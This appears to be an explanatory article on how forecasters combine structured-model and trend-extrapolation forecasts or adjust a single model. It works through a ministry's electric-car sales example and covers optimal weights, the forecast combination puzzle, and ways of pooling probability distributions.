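# Combining forecasts from structured models and trend extrapolation versus adjusting within one model

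## Two ways to use a model and a trend line together

Forecasters often have two forecasts of the same quantity. One is from a structured model, which computes it from stated causes and the relations between them. The other is from trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past values and extends it without modelling the causes. When the two disagree, the forecaster can average them, or can use a single model and adjust it. This choice comes up in economics, business planning and epidemiology, and more recently in forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach particular milestones.

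Suppose a transport ministry wants to know in which year electric cars will first make up half of its country's new-car sales. One analyst builds a structured model, with equations for how buyers respond to battery prices, fuel prices and the number of public chargers, and gets 2030. A second analyst uses only electric cars' share of past sales, fits a curve to ten years of figures, and gets 2040. The ministry needs one forecast to plan the power grid.

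### Combine, adjust the model, or adjust its answer

The ministry could average the two dates and plan for 2035. This is combination, which means making separate forecasts and merging their outputs, usually by a weighted average. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of work on the subject, covers only forecasts from "separate and non-interfering models". In the ministry's case, neither analyst changes anything in response to the other before the dates are averaged.

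The first analyst could instead use the sales trend inside her own model. If past sales grew more slowly than her equations imply, given how fast battery prices fell, she could weaken the assumed response to those prices until the model reproduces the past ten years. This moves her date to 2032. She could also cap how fast the share may grow, or add time as an input. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos use time as an input in section *5.6 Forecasting with regression* of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, where they model beer production with a time trend and the season. All three changes are forms of internal adjustment, which means changing a model's equations, inputs or parameters to account for further evidence, including a trend.

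Or she could leave the model alone and use her judgement to shift or widen its finished forecast, which is output adjustment. If 2030 seems too early, she might move the date to 2033, or keep 2030 and widen the range around it. Australia's official tourism forecasts are made this way, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe in *4.7 Judgmental adjustments*. A forecasting unit produces figures from statistical models, a technical committee adjusts them, and a committee of government and industry experts adjusts them again. The published forecasts for domestic tourism turned out too optimistic. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos advise adjusting only when the forecaster has important information that the model lacks.

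Internal and output adjustment can produce the same date, but they differ in what else they change and how easily others can check them. If the analyst weakens the model's response to battery prices, her forecasts for every other year change too, and so does her estimate of what a fuel tax would do. A colleague can check the new value against past sales. If she instead moves the final date by three years, nothing else in the model changes, and colleagues can't see her reasons unless she writes them down. She also risks counting the same fact twice, for example by adding a delay for scarce chargers when the model already accounts for chargers.

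There is some evidence that the difference matters for accuracy. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 empirical studies and concluded that judgement helps most as an input to a statistical method, less as a separate forecast, and least as a revision of a finished forecast. They had too few studies to quantify this ranking, and many did not report the conditions under which the forecasters worked. The ranking concerns expert judgement, so it does not settle whether a trend line belongs inside a structured model or beside it.

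A forecaster can use more than one of these options in turn. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends first combining several models and then carefully adjusting the result.

### Where the boundary blurs

The two analysts disagree less than it first seems. To forecast sales in 2030, the structured model needs the battery price in 2030, and the analyst probably gets it by extending the past decline in prices, so her causal equations depend on a trend extrapolation too. *11 Causal models and predictors*, a chapter of the open textbook *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, makes the same point about ice cream. Sales depend on the weather, so a sales forecast needs a weather forecast, and errors in the weather forecast carry over into the sales forecast. A fair test of such a model therefore uses the weather forecasts made at the time, because using the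 actual weather makes the model look better than it is.

The causal links in a structured model are also assumptions, which may be wrong. The same chapter cites a correlation of 0.62 between the number of storks in a country and its birth rate, and notes that a forecaster could use the first to predict the second. The two are correlated because larger countries have more storks and more births. A forecast based on storks can be useful while that pattern holds, but it would fail if hunting reduced the number of storks, because births would not fall as a result.

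A trend line also depends on causes it doesn't show, so extending it is reasonable only if those causes keep operating. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the real price of any natural resource would not rise, and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted, choosing five metals and a ten-year period. Prices of all five had been rising. Armstrong and Collopy extrapolated the recent trend for one of them, chromium, with a standard smoothing method, which forecast sharply rising prices. But long-run causes, such as better prospecting, cheaper extraction, recycling and substitutes, pushed prices down, and Simon won on all five metals.

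Armstrong and Collopy also show a forecast that starts with the recent rise and lets the long-run decline take over as the horizon lengthens. It does much better, but it is a retrospective illustration, so it doesn't test the method. The long-run decline was also a trend, so somebody had to decide which stretch of history to extend, and knowledge of the causes informed that decision.

Many working models mix the two approaches. The textbook section *1.4 Forecasting data and methods* describes three ways to forecast hourly electricity demand. An explanatory model uses temperature, population and the strength of the economy. A time series model uses only past demand. A mixed model uses both current demand and temperature in one equation. According to the section, a forecaster might still prefer the time series model because the system is poorly understood, its inputs are hard to forecast, the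 user doesn't care why demand changes, or the simpler model is more accurate.

Combination and output adjustment overlap too, at least for single numbers. The average of 2030 and 2040 is 2035, which is also what the first analyst would get by starting from 2030 and moving halfway towards the trend line:

½ × 2030 + ½ × 2040 = 2030 + ½ × (2040 − 2030) = 2035.

Wang and colleagues describe a competing forecast as a kind of correction to a baseline forecast. Combining forecasts and adjusting a model's output still differ in how the forecaster chooses the size of the correction. The weight in a combination usually comes from a rule or from past performance, while the size of an output adjustment comes from judgement about the case. The two methods no longer overlap when the forecasts are whole distributions, because averaging two distributions can produce a shape that shifting the first one could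 not.

Older writing on forecasting, including *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, often distinguishes an inside view, which predicts from the plans and workings of the particular case, from an outside view, which predicts from how similar cases turned out. These terms only partly match structured models and trend lines. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommends replacing "outside view" with narrower terms, such as "trend extrapolation", because people had come to use it for too many things.

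### Forecasts as probabilities

A probability distribution over dates assigns a probability to each possible year, so it shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single date does not. Its median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. An 80% interval runs from the date with 10% of the probability before it to the date with 10% after it. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this interval is the median plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, the same multiplier as in *3.5 Prediction intervals*. The tails are the parts of the distribution far from the median.

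Structured models usually get their distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst assigns probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the model, records the year in which electric cars reach half of sales, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle year of the sorted results. The spread of the results covers only the uncertainty the analyst put in, so if every run uses the same equations, adding more runs won't reveal errors in those equations.

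That further doubt is model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model itself is right, beyond uncertainty about its parameter values. Trend lines have it too. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a statistical forecast. The first three are random variation in the outcome, error in the estimated parameters, and doubt about settings such as how many past values to use. The other two are doubt about whether the model was right for the historical data and doubt about whether it will stay right.

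*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a 1980 exercise in which 43 economists and energy experts, convened at Stanford University, forecast world oil prices with ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Averaging the ten models under the central scenario gives about $39 a barrel for 1986, and the spread between the models implies a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

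Draper then recomputed the forecast with the missing uncertainty included. He assigned probabilities to all twelve scenarios, added a margin of error around each model's prediction, and simulated 100,000 prices. The median stayed at $39, but the 90% range widened to $20 to $92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, about 40% from differences between models under the same scenario, and the rest from the margin of error, whose size Draper had to choose. Even this wider forecast gave only about a 1% chance of a price below $14, so it would not have predicted the fall in price, though it would have given investors more reason to hedge.

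Forecasts of single numbers are usually scored by squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 2035 for something that happens in 2038 scores 3² = 9. What a forecaster should report depends on the measure, because the mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew the process generating it with a pessimist who always forecast almost zero. The statistician did much better on squared error, scoring 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist did slightly better on absolute error, scoring 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician had reported means rather than medians.

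Evaluating probability forecasts requires a scoring rule, a penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score, which the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and says so expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.20.

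The logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who nearly ruled out the actual outcome gets a very bad score. The continuous ranked probability score, which can be used for a distribution over dates, in effect adds up the Brier scores for "by this date" across every possible date. The true distribution scores best on average under each of these rules, but the rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is.

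### What the choice changes

Now suppose both of the ministry's analysts give bell-shaped distributions. The structured model's 80% interval is 2027 to 2033, and the trend line's is wider, at 2034 to 2046. The table compares the two forecasts with three ways of using both.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance of a date after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured model alone | 2030 | 2027–2033 | under 0.01% |
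| Trend line alone | 2040 | 2034–2046 | 50% |
| Combination: equal-weight average of the probabilities | 2033 | 2028–2044 | 25% |
| Internal adjustment: trend treated as independent evidence about the date | 2032 | 2029–2035 | under 0.01% |
| Output adjustment: model's forecast moved three years later | 2033 | 2030–2036 | about 0.1% |

The internal adjustment treats the two forecasts as independent measurements of the same date. The trend line's standard deviation is twice the model's, so its variance is four times as large and it gets a fifth of the weight, which moves the median from 2030 to 2032. The interval becomes slightly narrower than the model's own because two independent measurements give a more precise estimate than one. The result is correct if the forecasts are independent and their stated errors are right. But the forecasts are ten years apart and their 80% intervals do not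 overlap, which is a reason to suspect that at least one is wrong.

Averaging the probabilities gives half the weight to the possibility that the trend line is right, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a date after 2040.

Each approach could be carried out differently and give different numbers. An analyst who doubted her equations could build that doubt into the model, which would give her internal adjustment a long tail too. A judge could widen the finished forecast as well as move it. A combination of two forecasts that share the same mistake will be too narrow. Still, the medians in the last three rows differ by only a year or so, while the chance of a date after 2040 ranges from almost zero to 25%. The tail matters most to a ministry deciding whether to build power stations that might stand idle through the 2030s.

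## What averaging does to forecast errors

When one forecast is too high and another too low, averaging them cancels part of each error. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out how much this can help and which weights help most. Their example used two forecasts of the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953, both computed from past values alone. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors. The mean squared errors were 196 and 188 for the two forecasts and 150 for their plain average.

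Almost all of the gain from averaging came from five months in which the two forecasts missed in opposite directions. In July one was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so the average was 21 too low, a larger error than that of the better forecast.

### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose the transport ministry's two analysts also forecast electric cars' share of sales one year ahead, so their errors become known every year. Both forecasts are unbiased, so their errors average zero over time. The structured model's errors have a standard deviation of s1 = 2 percentage points, and the trend line's have s2 = 3. The correlation r measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion.

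If the ministry gives the model a weight of w and the trend line 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2.

For unbiased forecasts this is also the expected squared error. At its minimum, its derivative with respect to w is zero:

2w·s1² − 2(1 − w)·s2² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s1·s2 = 0.

Solving for w gives Bates and Granger's weight on the first forecast:

w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

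With r = 0.2, the best weight on the model is (9 − 1.2) / (13 − 2.4), or about 0.74. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 3.26, against 4 for the model alone. Equal weights give 3.85, so the ministry would gain a little even from a simple average. The table shows how these results change as the correlation rises.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights | Variance of the model alone |
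|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 3.26 | 3.85 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.86 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 | 4 |

In this example, equal weights beat the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. The best weights never do worse than the better forecast, because one option is to put all the weight on that forecast. But this holds only if the ministry knows s1, s2 and r.

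### Negative weights

When the correlation r between the two forecasts' errors is 0.8, the best weight on the model is 1.24, so the trend line gets −0.24. In general, the weaker forecast gets a negative weight when r exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, which is 2/3 here. When r is exactly 2/3, the weaker forecast gets zero weight.

With a negative weight on the trend line, the combined forecast lies outside the range of the two forecasts. If the model forecasts a share of 30% and the trend line 34%, the combination is about 29%. This happens because, at such a high correlation, the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and the trend line usually misses by more. When the trend line is above the model's forecast, both are probably too high. The gap between them is therefore evidence about the model's error, and the best correction is to move the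 model's forecast away from the trend line by about 0.24 times the gap.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, warn that the weights are very unstable in this region. If s1 = 2, s2 = 2.2 and r = 0.95, the model gets a weight of 1.38 and the trend line −0.38. Swapping the two standard deviations swaps the weights, so a small mistake in estimating the standard deviations can move the combined forecast a long way. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero for this reason, which makes the weights steadier but adds some bias. Radchenko and colleagues found zero to be an arbitrary limit. When they used the data to set how far below zero the weights could go, they cut errors by more than 20% relative to equal weights for unemployment forecasts in a European Central Bank survey.

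### What an average guarantees

One fact about averages needs no assumption about bias or correlation. For two errors e1 and e2,

((e1 + e2)/2)² = (e1² + e2²)/2 − ((e1 − e2)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of the average, and the first term on the right is the average of the two squared errors. The last term measures how far apart the forecasts are. Since a square cannot be negative, the squared error of the average never exceeds the average squared error. The same holds for any number of forecasts. In the airline example, the average of 196 and 188 is 192, and subtracting the disagreement term of 42 gives 150 for the average forecast.

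This result compares the combined forecast with the average member, so the combination can still be less accurate than the best member. In the ministry's case at r = 0.8, the equal-weight average has a squared error of 5.65, which is below the two forecasts' mean of 6.5 but above the model's 4. Averaging therefore helps someone who would otherwise pick a forecast at random, but it may increase the error for someone who knows which forecast is better.

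### Errors that the forecasts share

Suppose a purchase subsidy is about to end and both analysts overlook it, so both forecasts are 3 points too high on average. The combined forecast is then also 3 points too high on average, for any weights that sum to one. Adding more forecasts that make the same mistake doesn't remove this error. If each forecast also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, a single forecast has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging a hundred such forecasts lowers this to 9.04, but no number of them will bring it below 9. Elliott (2011) proves more generally, in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, that as the number of forecasts grows, only the error common to all of them remains, under both equal weights and the best weights.

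Negative weights can cancel a shared error if it affects some forecasts more than others, though *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026)

 points out that such weights can be unstable. A record of past errors offers another remedy. In the airline data, Liu and Vasnev noticed that the average's errors tended to persist from one month to the next, with a correlation of about 0.54. They added half of each month's error to the following month's forecast, and the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103, a larger gain than the one from averaging. This is an output adjustment made after a combination, by a fixed rule. It depends on recent feedback, however. When they tried it on a survey of US economic forecasters, most of the benefit had disappeared at a horizon of four quarters.

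Forecasts can also share errors without being biased, and the correlation r captures this. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, each with variance s², and every pair has the same correlation r. Their average has variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be s²/n. The correlated forecasts are therefore worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, which is their effective number. Three forecasts at r = 0.8 count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15. Ten count as 1.22, and no number of them can count as more than 1.25. Two forecasts at r = 0.2 count as 1.67. So a forecaster with one structured model would gain more from an equally accurate trend line with mostly separate errors than from nine further models built on the same assumptions.

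Professional forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated. Elliott compared the real GDP forecast errors of 1,229 pairs of forecasters in the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. Forecasters see much the same data and miss the same unforeseeable events.

### The forecast combination puzzle

A forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors, and the estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a term Stock and Watson introduced in 2004. Elliott shows it with 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the same survey. He estimated the best weights for each group from the first two-thirds of its record. These weights necessarily beat the simple average over that period, but in the final third the simple average did better for more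 than half of the groups.

The usual explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in weights estimated from a limited sample. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the theory. Bates and Granger's derivation treats the weight as a fixed number, but an estimated weight varies with the sample. If it varies independently of the forecasts, it adds this much to the variance of the combined forecast:

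variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts.

In the ministry's case at r = 0.2, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 10.6. If the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.3, it adds 0.09 × 10.6 = 0.95 to the combined forecast's error variance, which rises from 3.26 to 4.21. That is worse than using equal weights or the model alone.

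Claeskens and colleagues also simulated the problem a million times, with two forecasts and 30 past observations. When the forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the full formula raised the variance by about 3–4% compared with equal weights. Estimating only the two variances and treating the correlation as zero raised it very little in most cases. When one forecast was much better than the other, estimated weights did better than equal weights by up to about 15%. Smith and Wallis likewise support ignoring the correlation when estimating weights. In the ministry's case, this shortcut gives the model a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.74, and the variance rises only from 3.26 to 3.28. At r = 0.8 the shortcut does much worse, with a variance of 4.81.

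Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights are only slightly better than equal weights. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare the error added by estimating the weights with the gain from using the best ones. With m forecasts and T past outcomes, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, even under favourable conditions. For the ministry at r = 0.2, equal weights are 18% worse than the best weights, so estimated weights should beat equal weights after about six years of data. But if the standard deviations were 2 and 2.2 and the correlation 0.5, equal weights would be only 1.2% worse, and the ministry would need more than 80 years of data.

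Professional forecasters are closer to the second case, since their errors have similar variances. Elliott and Liao drew random sets of correlations for equally accurate forecasters, allowing only sets with no negative correlations or negative best weights. In the vast majority of these sets, the best weights improved on equal weights by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights. The gains were large mainly when many of the forecasts were near-copies of each other, and then it was best to drop the copies and average the rest.

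Structural change also makes estimated weights less reliable. If the subsidy ends and only the structured model accounts for it, weights estimated while the subsidy was in place will give that model too little weight. The ministry could estimate the weights from recent years only, but having fewer observations would increase the estimation error. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average when history is short or such changes are likely, though they also mention weights that change over time.

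Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, offer a different explanation, based on how researchers compare weighting schemes. Expected error changes little near the best weight, so two schemes that combine the same forecasts can use quite different weights and be almost equally accurate. Random variation in the outcomes easily hides the difference in accuracy. In one simulation where the best weight was 0.25, a standard method detected that equal weights were inferior less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. This helps to explain why studies so often fail to show that estimated weights are better. It does less to explain results like Elliott's, where the simple average did better in most groups.

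Frazier and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the usual two-step procedure, in which forecasters fit each model separately and then estimate the weights. They prove that, in large samples, fitting the models and the weights together gives better forecasts whenever the two procedures lead to different answers. For daily US share returns, the joint method clearly beat both equal weights and weights estimated in two steps. The result is somewhat relevant to the choice between combining and adjusting, because a jointly fitted combination is in effect one larger model, though it needs a great deal of data.

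Still, the simple average is not safe in all conditions. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that researchers have often removed poor forecasts before comparing methods, which favours equal weights. Studies in which the simple average does badly may also get less attention. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can change the average's accuracy a lot. If the ministry at r = 0.2 adds a second copy of the trend line and averages all three, the variance rises from 3.85 to 4.98, which makes the average worse than the model alone.

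### Weights without a record

For a one-off event, such as the year AI first reaches a particular milestone, there are no past errors from which to estimate s1, s2 or r, so the forecaster has to choose the weights by judgement. Equal weights are a reasonable place to start, because the simple average is the best combination if nothing distinguishes the forecasts in advance. Clemen and Winkler (1986) proposed prior beliefs that treat the forecasts alike in this way, in a study combining forecasts of US national product from four econometric models.

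A structured model and a trend line differ, so a forecaster may well have reason to trust one more. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one forecast has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 3, with r = 0.2, but the forecaster isn't certain which is which. Equal weights give a variance of 3.85 either way. Weights of 0.74 and 0.26 give 3.26 if the forecaster has favoured the better forecast and 5.62 if not, so on average they beat equal weights only if the forecaster is more than 75% sure. A forecaster who is 60% sure should give the favoured forecast a weight of about 0.55.

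Some methods set weights partly by judgement. *Combination of Forecasts*, a paper in *Management Science*, proposes one that doesn't need a long record of accuracy, and reports that it did well in simulations. The quality of its weights still depends on the quality of the judgements.

Even without a record of past errors, the forecaster can also look for redundancy by checking which forecasts share data and assumptions. Suppose there are three similar structured models, with errors correlated at 0.8, and one trend line that is equally accurate and independent of them. Equal weights on all four would give the trend line 25%, but its best weight is 46%. Averaging the three models first, and then averaging the result with the trend line, gives the trend line 50%, which is close to the best weight.

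Shared bias is harder to deal with. If the structured model and the trend line both assume that battery prices will keep falling as they have in the past, their agreement is weak evidence that the date they forecast is right. With no past errors to reveal the bias, the forecaster can only examine the assumption.

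## Averaging whole probability distributions

There are several ways to average two probability distributions over dates, and they can give very different answers. Suppose the ministry's structured model now gives a normal distribution centred on 2030 and its trend line gives one centred on 2040. Each has a standard deviation of 3 years, and the ministry weights them equally.

### Three kinds of average

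The linear pool averages probabilities. If F1(t) and F2(t) are the two forecasts' probabilities of arrival by date t, and w is the weight on the first, the pooled probability is

F(t) = w·F1(t) + (1 − w)·F2(t).

The model gives a 75% chance of arrival before 2032 and the trend line gives 0.4%, so the pool gives 38%. The pooled distribution has peaks at about 2030 and 2040, and its density at 2035 is half that at either peak. Its variance is the average of the two variances (9) plus the variance between the two centres (25), which makes 34, so its standard deviation is 5.8 years.

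The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. It takes a weighted geometric average of the two probability densities, f1 and f2, and divides by a constant C so that the total probability is one:

f(t) = f1(t)^w · f2(t)^(1 − w) / C.

A date gets a high pooled density only if neither forecast gives it a density near zero. Here the pooled distribution is normal, centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 3 years.

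Quantile averaging averages dates. If Q1(u) and Q2(u) are the dates by which the two forecasts give a probability u of arrival, then

Q(u) = w·Q1(u) + (1 − w)·Q2(u).

The model reaches a 10% chance in 2026 and the trend line reaches it in 2036, so the average reaches it in 2031. Repeating this for every probability gives the same distribution as the logarithmic pool in this example. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains why the result is a normal distribution: if the forecasts differ only in centre and width, quantile averaging keeps their shape and averages their centres and widths.

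| Method | Peaks | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance before 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2030 and 2040 | 5.8 years | 2027–2043 | 38% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2035 | 3 years | 2031–2039 | 16% |
| Quantile averaging | 2035 | 3 years | 2031–2039 | 16% |

The year 2035 is in the tail of both distributions, because the model gives only a 5% chance of a later date and the trend line only a 5% chance of an earlier one.

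The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging differ when one forecast is narrower than the other. The 80% intervals used earlier were 2027–2033 for the model and 2034–2046 for the trend line. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two lower endpoints and the mean of the two upper endpoints, which gives 2030.5 to 2039.5, centred on 2035. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the narrower forecast, so its interval is 2028 to 2036, centred on 2032. The ministry got the same centre when it treated the trend as independent evidence inside its model, because both calculations multiply the densities. The logarithmic pool's interval is wider than the ministry's because the pool counts each forecast as half as much evidence.

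For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example in which two experts assign an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, or odds of 1:99 and 1:9. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1:30, a probability of 3.2%. The linear pool gives 5.5%.

The logarithmic pool's result also depends on whether the forecaster pools the odds of a single event or full densities. Taking the geometric mean of the odds on "before 2032" gives about 10%, but pooling the densities and then calculating the probability gives 16%. The linear pool gives 38% either way. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that only a linear formula keeps the same form for densities, cumulative probabilities and single events.

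### When each average is right

If exactly one of the two sources is right, and w is the probability that it is the first, the linear pool is the correct probability. With w at 50%, the model and the trend line are equally likely to be right. Arrival before 2032 has a 75% chance if the model is right and almost no chance if the trend line is right. Bayesian model averaging, a linear pool whose weights are the models' probabilities of being true, rests on the same assumption.

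If both sources are noisy estimates of the same quantity, their errors partly cancel, and a date in the middle becomes more likely than either centre. The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging suit this case. However, a ten-year gap between such estimates is unlikely. If their errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 3 years each, they would differ by at least ten years only about 2% of the time.

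In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (2023), Howerton, Runge and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. They averaged four models with different transmission rates, two of which assumed that immunity wanes. Total cases over a year depended heavily on waning. An epidemic that died out after one wave caused 500 to 1,000 cases, and one that persisted caused 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool had a peak in each range, but the second peak of the quantile average fell between them, at 1,000 to 1,500 cases. The linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes.

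The result changed for the largest number of cases in a single week. That peak came before waning could matter, so the models disagreed mainly about the transmission rate, and quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes. It scored better on 71% when the true rate was the mean of the four models' rates, which made their differences like sampling error. Howerton and colleagues generated the outcomes from the same kinds of model that made the forecasts, so the experiment shows how the methods perform when the right answer lies within the models' range. A forecaster can't use it to determine which situation applies to a real disagreement.

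A structured model and a trend line may disagree both because their assumptions differ and because their data are noisy. If the model assumes that chargers will run short and the trend line implies that they won't, the average of the two dates describes a future that neither analyst expects. If they disagree because each analyst had only ten noisy years of sales figures, averaging the dates is reasonable. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which may call for one method within groups and another between them. The ministry could, for example, average the quantiles of three similar structured models and then combine the result with the trend line's forecast in a linear pool.

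When forecasts differ only because of noise, a linear pool exaggerates the chance of extreme dates, which might lead the ministry to pay for spare capacity it doesn't need. Quantile averaging understates that chance when the forecasts reflect a real disagreement.

### Long tails and events that may never happen

A small probability of a very late date can make a pooled mean much later. Suppose the trend analyst moves 10% of her probability to dates around 2240, because sales might stall for generations. The mean of the linear pool moves from 2035 to 2045, while its median moves by only about a month. If she instead gives that 10% to "never", the pool has no finite mean. Readers of a pooled AI timeline, such as those from the research group Epoch AI, therefore need to know whether the headline date is a mean or a median.

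Medians are safer, but they can move too. If both analysts give a 20% chance that electric cars never reach half of sales, and spread the other 80% over dates in the same proportions as before, the pooled median moves from 2035 to 2038. This is because reaching 50% of the total probability now takes 62.5% of the probability on actual dates (50/80). If "never" had more than half the probability, there would be no median date.

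The three methods also treat "never" differently when only one source allows for it. Suppose the trend analyst gives it 20% and the model gives it zero. The linear pool gives it 10%. The logarithmic pool gives it zero because it multiplies the probabilities, so either source can rule out a possibility by itself. Quantile averaging gives it 20%, because the average of a date and "never" is "never". Many structured models assign no probability to "never" only because nobody programmed a way for the process to stop, and a logarithmic pool would then give the event a 100% chance of eventually happening.

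### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A linear pool, or average, of calibrated forecasts is generally underconfident, meaning that its distribution is too wide. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the problem also affects yes-or-no forecasts.

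Gneiting and Ranjan later gave a short proof that covers both cases and shows the direction of the error. It uses the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the actual outcome. Over many forecasts of a continuous quantity, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, so it varies less than theirs do. The pool's probabilities therefore cluster towards the middle, and outcomes fall in the tails of its distribution less often than that distribution implies.

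In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities and some noise. Each of three forecasters sees one of the quantities and gives a correct distribution based on it. The linear pool has an average variance of 4.17 and the quantile average 3.5, but the actual squared error of their shared centre is only 2.83, so both distributions are too wide, the linear pool more so. When he simulated this case, both methods still beat every individual forecaster on the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.96 and quantile averaging 0.95, against 1.05 for a single forecaster. Someone who saw all three quantities would have scored 0.68, so most of the possible gain would have come from sharing the information, and no average of the finished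 forecasts could recover it.

These theorems assume that every source is calibrated, but many aren't. The ten oil-price models that Draper examined, for example, were far too confident. A linear pool's extra width helps when sources are overconfident. Cooke (2022), *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, covers 49 studies of expert judgement. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 of them, and that of the equally weighted linear pool in only two.

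Other evidence favours quantile averaging. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* compares the two methods on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation and, according to Wang and colleagues, recommends averaging quantiles. They also cite work by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both other pools when the individual forecasts had large biases. The disagreement is understandable because the better method depends on how overconfident the sources are and how far apart their centres are. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes an intermediate method.

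A forecaster with a long record can correct the pool's width directly with the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled probability through an adjustable curve to narrow or widen the distribution. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes its use for forecasts of when an event will happen, which have the same form as forecasts of an arrival date. But the forecaster has to estimate the curve's two parameters and the weight from past outcomes, which don't exist for a one-off milestone.

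### Extremising

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, towards 0 or 1. The usual formula replaces p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is greater than 1. This multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 60% has its odds squared from 1.5 to 2.25 and becomes 69%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an average forecast away from 50% can make it more accurate. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, errors can lower a forecaster's answer a lot but raise it very little, which pulls the average towards 50%. The other reason is that sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence. If they lack different parts of it, the group has more evidence than any member, so its forecast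 should be more confident than theirs.

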